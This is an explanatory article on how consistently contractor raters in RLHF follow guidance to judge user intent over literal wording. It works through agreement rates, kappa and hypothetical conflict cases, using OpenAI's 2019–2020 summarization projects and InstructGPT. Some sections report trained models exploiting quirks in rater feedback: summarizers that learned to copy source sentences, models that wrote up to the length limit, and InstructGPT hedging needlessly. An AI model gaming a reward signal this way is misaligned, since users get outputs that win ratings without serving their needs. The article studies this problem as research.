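# How consistently contractor raters follow guidance to judge intent over literal wording

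## What the guidance asks of raters and what agreement rates measure

AI companies train chatbots partly on human judgments of the chatbots' answers. Contractor raters do much of this judging. Companies pay them, often through a data vendor, to score or rank a model's responses. Researchers also call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. They work from written guidelines. Some of these include intent-over-literal guidance, which is an instruction to reward the response that serves what the user meant, even if another response fits the user's words better.

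Raters' judgments become training data, so if raters reward literal answers, the model learns to give literal answers, whatever the company wrote in its guidelines. No published study appears to measure how often contractor raters fall back on the literal words when the guidance tells them to judge intent. Researchers do publish agreement rates, which measure how often two people give the same rating to the same item. Raters who ignore the guidance can still agree with each other, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that they follow it.

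### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. The trade is now far larger. The vendor Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). One Mercor worker in the feature scored a chatbot's conversations with users who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, judging how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates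 with advanced degrees among those who do this work.

The basic task is the preference comparison: the rater sees two or more responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking into all its pairs, six from a ranking of four and 36 from a ranking of nine. The pairs then train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the usual formula. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

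P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the responses raters chose are more likely to win. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

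This formula does not include the rater's reason for choosing A. Lambert notes that even when raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, developers often reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. The winning response may still be a poor answer, since it only has to beat the alternatives shown. Because of cost, only one rater judged most InstructGPT comparisons, so one person's literal reading could enter the training data without a second opinion.

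Human comparisons are no longer the only source of this signal. Developers also have AI models judge responses, sometimes against checklists written for each prompt, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI data in the latest models is unknown. People do still read real conversations. Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. But outsiders see little of how companies collect the data. The buyer and the vendor agree on long instructions full of corner cases and priorities, and as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers given a set of preferences "follow the instructions or their innate values".

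### The literal reading and the intent reading

A user might write, "I want to visit Sydney in summer, so what should I pack for July?" Response A lists clothes for July, and Response B says that Sydney's summer runs from December to February. The literal reading judges a response only by the words of the request, so A is better because it answers the question asked. The intent reading judges a response by the purpose the rater infers from the request and its context. The user wants a summer trip but has the wrong month for it, so B is more useful, and guidance to judge intent over literal wording favors it.

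An item like this one, where the two readings lead to different ratings, is a conflict case. Most requests are not conflict cases. Someone who asks for three tips in bullet points usually wants exactly that, and a rater will choose the same response whether judging by wording or by purpose, so only conflict cases can show which reading a rater uses.

At least two companies have given raters guidance of this type. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to favor answering the question users meant to ask, even if they had worded it wrongly. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page document in which Apple has raters identify explicit and implicit instructions, judge whether an answer meets the user's "need or intent", and then compare two responses. Raters can still end up favoring literal wording under Apple's scheme, because they score "following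 instructions" separately from overall satisfaction, and the rating tool blocks the top satisfaction score for a response that fails to follow instructions. Implied instructions count, so a careful rater can still reward Response B, but a rater who considers only the written instructions cannot give it the top score.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the number of items on which two people give the same label, divided by the number of items they both labeled. It flatters raters, because people who guess will often match. Two people who flip coins over pairs of responses agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. Its best-known form is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, defines as

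kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

"Observed" is the raw agreement. "Chance" is how often the two raters would match if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can also be used when some ratings are missing.

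When there are two options and raters choose each about half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and the kappa formula simplifies to twice the observed rate minus one. Raw agreement of 63% then gives a kappa of about 0.26, 73% gives 0.46, and 77% gives 0.54. Agreement of 73% is therefore a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Two groups of InstructGPT raters had raw rates close to the higher two, at 72.6% and 77.3%.

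This shortcut is reasonable for preference comparisons if the company shuffles which response appears first, since neither position should then win much more often than the other. It badly overstates kappa when one label dominates. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 people into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and asked everyone to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group that gave its personal opinion reached 73.9% raw agreement. The shortcut would give a kappa of 0.48, but the actual kappa was 0.20, which implies that the raters would have matched about two times in three by chance.

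*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an AI system should apply a remembered user preference, reports the extreme case. Annotators checked whether the preference was still valid in 400 situations and agreed on every one, yet kappa was undefined. They gave the same label throughout, so chance agreement was 1 and the formula divided zero by zero. *PairPref* notes that "agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions", and conflict cases are exceptions of this sort.

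### How a headline rate can hide failure on intent

In a hypothetical batch, 8% of the items are conflict cases, and two raters agree on 74% of the other items. Those other items contribute 0.92 × 0.74, or 68.1 percentage points, to the overall agreement rate. The rest of the rate depends on how often the raters agree on the conflict cases.

If raters split evenly, each choosing the literal response half the time, any two raters match on half of the conflict cases. That adds 4 points, for a total of 72.1%. If every rater reads literally, they match on all of the conflict cases, which adds 8 points, for a total of 76.1%. The overall agreement rate is four points higher in the second case, even though the raters judged every conflict case contrary to the guidance.

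| How raters treat the conflict cases (hypothetical) | Agreement between raters | Kappa, balanced choices | Agreement with researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All read for intent | 76.1% | 0.52 | 76.1% |
| Even split | 72.1% | 0.44 | 72.1% |
| All read literally | 76.1% | 0.52 | 68.1% |

Kappa can't distinguish raters who read literally from raters who read for intent, because it rises and falls with the raw agreement rate, which can be the same for both groups. If each rater independently picks the literal response with probability q, two raters agree on a share q² + (1 − q)² of the conflict cases, and swapping q for 1 − q leaves that sum unchanged. The total agreement rate is therefore 74.6% whether raters read literally nine times in ten or read for intent nine times in ten.

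Agreement with researchers, shown in the table's last column, falls as raters become more literal, but by only 8 points between perfect compliance and none. The column assumes that researchers label every conflict case by intent and that raters match them on 74% of everything else. Ouyang and colleagues reported a margin of 1.5 points either way on one of their agreement rates. A margin of that size would leave the share of literal readings uncertain by about 19 percentage points in each direction, even if the rate on ordinary items were known exactly, which it is not. A total of 68.1% could come from raters who read every conflict case literally, or from raters who always follow the guidance on those cases but match the researchers on only 65.3% of the rest.

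Reporting conflict cases separately solves this problem but requires many items. Under these assumptions, a batch of 1,000 comparisons would contain 80 conflict cases, enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about 11 points.

The 8% is made up, since no count of conflict cases seems to exist. InstructGPT's raters did mark 7.9% of test prompts as "intent unclear", but that is a different category. It covers prompts where the rater cannot tell what the user wants, while in a conflict case the purpose must be clear enough to outweigh the words. The true share of conflict cases could be well below 8% in a batch of everyday requests, or well above it in a batch that a company has selected for difficulty. The smaller the share, the less can be learned about them from any overall rate.

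### Consistency and correctness

Raters who match each other are consistent, but they are correct only if they match the guidance. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They found that teams rely on agreement because it is easy to calculate, and they warned that annotators can agree even when they all misunderstand the concept or follow vague instructions in the same way. Several interviewees knew this but still pursued high agreement because they felt outsiders would not accept the data without it.

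Some teams measure agreement and accuracy separately. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, had three trained raters score each response. All three agreed 81% of the time, and the study separately checked their accuracy against 210 items that a more expert team had labeled. The second check was needed because an agreement rate counts a mistake shared by all three raters as agreement.

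A majority vote does not correct a shared mistake either. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, point out that people with expertise may be outnumbered. If two out of three raters do not know that July is winter in Sydney, the majority will favor the packing list.

That possibility also shows how little a single choice reveals about a rater's reasons. Harvey and colleagues separate several sources of bad labels, most of which could lead a rater to choose Response A. The rater may have made a plain error, by skipping the instruction about intent or focusing too much on the word "July". The guidelines may be ambiguous because they have no clause about users with mistaken assumptions. The prompt may lack a deciding fact, such as whether the user has already booked flights for July. Or the rater may believe that a good assistant answers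 the question and does not correct people. Retraining the rater would help with the first of these problems and do little for the others, but all of them are recorded as the same vote for A. Annotators rarely record which guideline they relied on, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes, so researchers usually cannot find out whether a rater applied an intent clause.

There is good evidence that detailed written guidelines can make people far more consistent by replacing their personal views with a shared standard. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people given full guidelines on hate speech reached 93.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. A group given the same question with only a short definition reached 72.5% and 0.15, no better than people giving their own opinions. It is doubtful how far this result applies to judging intent. Unlike the criteria for hateful posts, what each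 user will have meant cannot be listed in a guideline in advance, and Harvey and colleagues use judging a speaker's intent as their example of an extremely subjective task.

Pushing for high agreement on a concept that is hard to code consistently can also distort the results. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how UCLA researchers worked hard to get high agreement when sorting television programs by type of violence. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders presumably applied their rules correctly, but few viewers would have grouped the two shows together.

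So correctness depends on whose label is the standard, and in practice it is usually the label of the researchers who wrote the guidance. That is fair when the aim is to apply one belief that the dataset's makers have written down, as when a social media company needs moderators to apply its content policy. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation. A company that writes an intent rule can decide that B wins the Sydney comparison, and a rater who picks A has departed from the rule.

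But the rule refers to what the user wanted, and the researchers have no special knowledge of that. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers did not write the prompts, so a labeler's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended. They also say they do not claim that researchers, labelers or customers are the right source of preferences. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a rater's score against "the researchers" depends partly on which researcher supplied the label. InstructGPT's labelers generally could not see the context in which a customer would use an answer. A rater who sees the Sydney question without that context cannot tell whether the traveler has already booked flights for July, and neither can the researcher who grades the rater's choice.

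## OpenAI's summary labeling in 2019 and 2020

In two OpenAI projects a year apart, contractor raters judged summaries and researchers measured how often the raters' choices matched their own. In the first, raters agreed with researchers only somewhat more often than chance. In the second, they agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Neither project told raters to judge intent over literal wording, but both asked them to judge whether a short text does the job of a longer one, which is hard to reduce to a checklist. In the first project, the researchers came to suspect that raters were checking something easier.

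### Fast labels in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction, in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles or Reddit posts. The Reddit task is known as TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put on summaries of their own posts. For each item, a rater saw four outputs and picked the best.

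The researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves. Scale handled quality control by teaching the task to a few trusted raters, collecting items on which several of them agreed, and using those items to filter out freelancers who did poorly. Scale also had to return labels quickly, because the model kept changing during training and raters had to judge its latest outputs. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labels typically came back in about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

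To check the data afterward, two authors labeled a sample of 100 items that five raters had each judged. An author and a rater chose the same output 44% of the time on the happy-style task, which the paper calls sentiment, and 38% of the time on TL;DR, each with a margin of 5 points. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so the kappa formula puts these rates at about 0.25 and 0.17. The authors matched each other 62% and 61% of the time, or 0.49 and 0.48 after the correction. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the author–rater rates, but the detailed table in its appendix lists those as agreement between two raters.)

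On sentiment, raters agreed with the authors more often (44%) than with each other (38%), as one would expect if they were trying to apply the authors' standard and making random mistakes. On TL;DR, they agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the authors (38%). They may have shared a standard of their own, but the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

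### Models that learned to copy

After training on 60,000 comparisons, the summarization models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred the models' summaries to the human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred a much cruder method, which took the first three sentences of the source, to the reference summaries on 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

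Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. On this explanation, the raters followed their instructions, which were incomplete: they required raters to mark down information that did not appear in the text but did not mention copying. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles. A version that had first learned from human-written summaries copied far less and was accurate on only 11 and 20, respectively.

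But accuracy does not explain why raters preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which OpenAI considered accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The second explanation is that raters want to work quickly, which OpenAI wrote they could do by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". This would be close to a literal reading of the instructions, since a copied sentence always meets the requirement to add nothing new, whether or not it is a useful summary.

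The researchers inferred this shortcut from the raters' choices and did not report testing it directly. Their check of agreement between authors and raters could not test it, because all 100 items came from the model before it had trained on human feedback, when only about 4% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries were copied. One pattern is slight evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut, in which raters accept any copied sentence. The trained model copied the opening words of 28% of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of posts that began with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". If raters had accepted any copied sentence, their feedback would not have steered the model away from these openings. However, the researchers point out that the model also skipped them before this training.

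The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), cast doubt on part of the diagnosis. Several of the same researchers worked on it, and this time they trained and supervised the raters themselves. These raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article, which they scored 6.23 out of 7, to the reference summary, which they scored 5.54. The researchers examined 143 of the judgments and looked closely at the 20 in which a rater had favored the copied opening by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. This was probably because the references were highlights from news websites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The copied openings were also 50% longer, and adjusting for length cut their score to 5.68.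 The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably.

On news articles, the 2019 raters may have been right more often than the researchers thought. This is less likely for Reddit posts, because the posters wrote the reference summaries themselves. In 2020, raters gave low scores to summaries copied from the openings of Reddit posts, reversing the 2019 result. Better rating could explain the change, but so could better data, because the team had also removed posts with very short or very long reference summaries.

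Stiennon and colleagues also calculated how often the rule "choose the summary that copies more" would agree with people. On summaries from one of their models, it matched raters 58% of the time and researchers 62% (plus or minus about 4 points). The rule did not predict raters' choices better than researchers' choices, as it should have if raters were still using copying as a shortcut.

Length was a bigger problem. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the limit. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after controlling for length. For their next project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) told raters to pick the summary that made better use of its length. They found that length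 had an insignificant effect on quality ratings. The instruction may have been enough to stop raters from rewarding length itself, though the texts and models had also changed.

### Hourly pay and regular feedback in 2020

For the 2020 project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through Upwork and the labeling services Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a small group of raters, then drafted instructions for everyone else. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some items, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who fell below a minimum for speed or for agreement with the researchers were not kept on.

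After training, raters could still ask the researchers questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements on video calls. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they differed. The researchers fired the lowest performers, dropped the fast turnaround and sent out work in large batches.

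The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly from most to least important: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. "Purpose" meant that the summary should serve the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice. The researchers said there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another and that raters would learn to do this through practice and feedback. The agreement rates therefore reflect coaching as well as the written guidance, so a company that only sends a document to a vendor should not expect to match them.

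In one published item, raters had to weigh essence against accuracy. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and was having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A covered both problems but wrongly said that she doubted whether to try on dresses. Summary B said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed the general point. The instructions ranked essence above accuracy, so A looks like the better choice under them, but three of the seven raters chose B. However, the researchers selected this item from ten disputed ones as an illustration, and they gave no agreement rate for items of this type.

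OpenAI's main agreement figures come from comparisons between summaries written by a single model. On these, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). Across all the training data, OpenAI estimated that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

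Taking the most common answer of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% where enough people had judged the same items. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, because it wanted to cover more comparisons. Leaving out raters with poorer agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate, and leaving out answers that raters had marked as uncertain made it worse. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so even a weak rater's labels can be useful, but a shared habit of reading literally would not cancel out.

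### Why the two projects are hard to compare

The raw rates from the two years cannot be compared directly, because guessing gives 25% with four options and 50% with two. The table shows the raw rate, with the rate corrected for chance in brackets. The 2020 column covers only the comparisons between one model's summaries.

| Who is compared | 2019, sentiment | 2019, TL;DR | 2020, TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
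| Rater and researcher | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two raters | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) | 69% (0.37) |
| Two researchers | 62% (0.49) | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |

On TL;DR, the researchers were about as consistent with each other in 2020 as in 2019. The raters' agreement with the researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, or to 0.46 using the estimate for all the training data. Differences in measurement probably account for only part of this large gain. Even after the correction, picking one summary out of four is harder than picking one out of two, particularly when two of the four are about equally good.

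The 2020 figures also leave out every comparison in which either person rated the summaries equally good. Those were likely close calls, so excluding them should make agreement look higher. In 2019, raters had to choose one of the four summaries. The 77% figure comes from a subset the researchers chose because they had labeled more of it than anything else. They had also kept raters partly for agreeing with them, so some of the improvement may reflect who stayed rather than any change in how individuals judged.

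Almost everything else changed too. The 2020 raters had longer instructions, personal feedback and no 30-minute turnaround, and they judged summaries from better models. Before reading each post, they wrote down what they took its summaries to mean, and the researchers found that this helped expose ambiguous wording. Hourly pay may have given the raters less reason to rush, but only an experiment that varied pay alone could show that. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed to the gain.

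Agreement between raters can vary even when the procedure stays the same. Wu and colleagues kept most of the 2020 process and many of its raters. Raters who had read an entire book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summary of it was better. On smaller tasks, in which raters judged summaries of other summaries, they agreed less when the input text was less coherent.

### Researchers as an imperfect answer key

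In the 2020 figures, raters matched researchers four percentage points more often than researchers matched each other. This doesn't show that raters had become better at the task than the researchers, because the gap is smaller than its margin of error and is partly an artifact. If all three rates in the last column described the same people judging the same items, raters and researchers could match at most about 71% of the time on average, because agreement between two groups is limited by the agreement within each group. Any agreement above that level must come from sampling error or a different mix of items.

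The 73% agreement between researchers suggests that one researcher's choice is an unreliable standard for judging raters. Suppose each comparison has an answer that the researchers would settle on, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 73% when a is about 84%. A perfect rater, who always picked the settled answer, would therefore match a single researcher only about 84% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that the combined vote of three or more raters matched researchers 84% of the time on these comparisons, with a standard error of 3 points. As a group, the raters had little room to improve by this measure.

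When researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, though, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the increase may reflect deference to a persuasive colleague, but it suggests that much of the original disagreement came from details that one person had missed or trade-offs they had not yet settled. A company testing raters on an intent rule would do better to grade them against answers its researchers have discussed than against one researcher's first choice. But the team called a good summary fairly easy to define and warned that researchers' labels are probably not the right "gold standard" for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

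The highest agreement a rater can reach with a researcher also depends on how hard the item is. Researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest. If cases where intent conflicts with literal wording are as hard as the hardest summary comparisons, a rater who always chose the answer the researchers would settle on could expect to match a single researcher at most 77% of the time. A company that treated every mismatch as a literal reading would then misjudge that rater on nearly a quarter of the items.

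## InstructGPT's labelers and the instruction to answer what the user meant

OpenAI's InstructGPT project (2022) is the clearest public case of a company telling contractor raters to judge intent over literal wording. Unlike raters on the summary projects, who always had to pick the better summary, InstructGPT's raters judged responses to whatever OpenAI's customers had typed, so they often had to work out what the customer wanted before ranking anything. OpenAI published its method of choosing raters, how often they agreed with each other, and part of its guidelines, but not how often raters applied the rule about intent.

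### The guidelines

Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for the project's final evaluations, in which raters compared the finished models. Raters judged whether each response was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response followed the user's intention, and one example was "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". OpenAI also wanted raters to favor clear writing, not to assume that "football" meant American football, and to reward a request for clarification if the instruction was too confusing.

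Another item in the list bars a response from assuming extra context, apart from facts about the world, unless the task implies it. In OpenAI's examples, a polite reply to an email the user pastes in should not make up that the user is busy but free next weekend, while a response to a request for an email to Socrates can invent the details.

Some prompts contained no instruction. A customer might enter several movie reviews, each followed by its sentiment, and then a review with nothing after it. Raters had to infer that the customer wanted the missing sentiment. Because such prompts contain no request to take literally, they can test whether a rater works out the user's purpose but not whether the rater puts that purpose above the user's words.

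Intent also counted for more in producing the training data than in the final evaluations. For the training data, OpenAI told raters to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important quality. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. They could still prefer a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical advice. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluation instructions, so the wording raters had while producing the training data may have been different.

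### Where two of the rules conflict

A user might write, "I'm sick of all this spam, so how do I delete my email account?" Response A gives the steps for deleting the account. Response B explains how to filter and block spam and does not mention deletion. Two raters could disagree about which is better, and each could cite a line in the guidelines. One might prefer B, thinking that the user really wants the spam to stop and has asked the wrong question. The other might prefer A, thinking that the user wants to close the account and that B assumes, with no support in the prompt, that the user would be happy to keep it.

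A response can correct the user packing for a Sydney summer in July by relying on a fact about the world, which OpenAI allowed, but correcting the email user requires guessing what that person wants. The guidelines therefore help raters more when a user has made a factual mistake than when the user may have chosen a poor way to reach a goal. Raters probably agree more often about factual mistakes, but OpenAI did not report agreement for either type.

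For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which response they would prefer from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This doesn't settle the email example either, since some people would welcome the advice about spam and others would find it presumptuous. A rater would often see a third response that gave the deletion steps and also mentioned spam filters, and both raters might rank it first, though they would still disagree about how to rank A and B.

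InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine responses at once, so one misreading could affect many training comparisons. If four of nine responses answer the literal question and five answer the intended one, a rater who misreads the user's purpose and ranks the four literal responses highest reverses 4 × 5 = 20 of the 36 pairs. The paper does not explain how OpenAI calculated the margins of error on the project's agreement rates. If OpenAI treated each pair as a separate judgment, those margins may be too narrow.

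Before ranking the responses, raters scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it. Two of these questions were whether the response failed to follow the correct instruction or task, and whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. A response that satisfied the constraint but failed the task would often have followed the user's wording but not their intent. OpenAI could have used these answers to find likely conflicts between wording and intent and check how raters ranked those responses. Ouyang and colleagues used the answers to compare models and reported no agreement rates for them.

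### Screening for a different skill

OpenAI chose its main group of raters with a four-part test:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that might cause strong negative feelings.
- They ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality.
- They wrote responses to a small set of sensitive prompts, and researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

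Researchers had labeled the flagging and ranking items themselves. They looked for 75% agreement with their labels on each, and an average score of 6 on the written responses. They treated these as soft cutoffs and used judgment to make the final choice.

Only the ranking exercise seems likely to have tested the rule about intent, and it would have been a weak test. The actual share of conflict cases is unknown, but if it were 8%, as in the hypothetical batch in the first section, a candidate who matched researchers on 82% of the other items could get every conflict case wrong and still score 75%.

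*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the role of raters' judgments in training, classifies InstructGPT as a case of "extension", in which raters apply the designers' own judgment to more items than the designers could label themselves. It cites as evidence the 75% entry cutoff and OpenAI's statement that the model was being aligned to its researchers' preferences. If that classification is right, the most useful figure would be how often raters agreed with researchers during the actual work. OpenAI had published that figure for its 2020 summaries, but for InstructGPT it published only the entry cutoff and how often raters agreed with each other.

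### Why unscreened raters agreed more often

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them, to see whether people who had not produced the training data would like the model too. Their agreement rate was 77.3% (± 1.3 points). Ouyang and colleagues called the rates quite high for such a complex task.

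The 4.7-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the margins are right, but it does not imply a large difference between individual raters. By the formula used earlier for researchers, the screened raters picked the answer their group would settle on about 84% of the time, and the unscreened raters about 87%.

The paper does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the test was mainly about sensitive content, which raters flagged in only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model. OpenAI also wanted a team whose members could recognize sensitive speech about many groups, and a team chosen that way might well disagree more than one hired without a test.

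The two groups may also have judged different items. The screened raters labeled the training data, mostly by comparing outputs of similar models. The unscreened raters produced no training data, and if their rate comes only from the evaluations, it includes comparisons between the original GPT-3 and a much better InstructGPT model, which would be easier to judge. People in the 2020 summary project also agreed more often on easy pairs.

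The unscreened raters may have agreed more because more of them read prompts literally. In the hypothetical batch, a shared habit of reading prompts either literally or for intent added four points to agreement. The difference here is close to that, so the published rates can't confirm this or rule it out. The mix of items is a simpler explanation because it requires no assumption about how the raters think.

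The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about as often as the screened raters did, which is some evidence that the two groups had similar standards overall. However, a large gap in quality between the two models would produce this result even if the groups treated conflict cases differently.

### Predicting one group of raters from another

OpenAI also split the screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. It held out each group in turn, with three training runs each time. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time (plus or minus 0.4 points) and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time (plus or minus 0.9 points).

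The drop of 2.8 points is small, so most of what the reward models learned was common to the whole team. If each rater had followed their own standard, accuracy on the fifth group would have fallen much closer to 50%. The 72.4% accuracy is also almost the same as the rate at which two screened raters agreed. If the items were similar, a reward model could therefore predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice could.

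The standard the raters shared may not have been the one in the guidelines. If most raters read prompts literally, that habit would carry over from four groups to the fifth just as well as a habit of reading for intent. All five groups had also passed the same screening and had access to the same chat room, where researchers answered their questions.

### Unclear prompts and speculative questions

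OpenAI told raters to infer the user's intent as best they could, but to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. One of the InstructGPT paper's realistic examples of a customer prompt is, in full, "start with where". Skipping a prompt like this is sensible because any label would be a guess, but it also removes some of the prompts on which raters would disagree most about intent. OpenAI did not report how many prompts raters skipped.

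Some unclear prompts stayed in the data. Raters marked 7.9% of the test prompts "intent unclear". The paper's table leaves that row blank for the training and validation data, where raters used the label "ambiguous" instead. They applied it to 5.1% and 6.4% of the two sets of prompts that came with human-written answers, to 8.0% of the reward model's validation prompts, and also to 7.9% of its training prompts. OpenAI changed its labels during the project, so "intent unclear" may have replaced "ambiguous", but the paper does not say that the two mean the same thing. It also gives no agreement rate for prompts with either label.

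Raters could misjudge what a customer wanted, since they had not written the prompt. But contractors had written about 6,600 of the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model. For those prompts, OpenAI could have asked the writer what the prompt meant and compared the answer with another rater's reading. This would have measured raters against a known intention instead of against each other, but the paper reports no such check.

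Early in the project, OpenAI asked raters to mark whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the response. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content, insulted a protected group or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. These are easier to answer from the text alone, but they cover less, and most of them applied so rarely that OpenAI could not find statistically significant differences between models.

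OpenAI did not publish agreement rates for the old and new questions, so it is unknown whether the change made raters more consistent. Later work suggests there was reason to worry about the broad question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two sets of human ratings, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Judging a user's intent also requires speculating about things outside the text, but OpenAI kept it as part of the overall ranking rather than breaking it into narrower questions.

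Raters seemed to find the guidelines easy to follow. Of the 19 who replied to a voluntary, anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 11 strongly agreed and 8 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Only about half of the team replied, and they may have been the more satisfied half. Their answers are also weak evidence of consistency, since the team disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, and raters who disagree, like the two in the email example, can both find the instructions clear.

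### Mistakes in the trained model

InstructGPT's mistakes give some indirect evidence about how raters applied the guidelines. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, although the guidelines told raters to favor a response that rejected a false premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because few prompts in the training data contained a false premise. If they were right, the mistake doesn't show that raters failed to follow the guidelines, because they rarely faced this type of conflict. The agreement rates would also be almost no evidence of how they handled it.

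The model also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately. The researchers thought this came partly from their own guidance, which told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may have rewarded hedging in general. If so, they read the guidance literally, because a hedged answer sounds humble even when the facts are plain. This explanation is unconfirmed, as the paper reports no check of the comparisons in which raters chose hedged answers.

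### What OpenAI has published since

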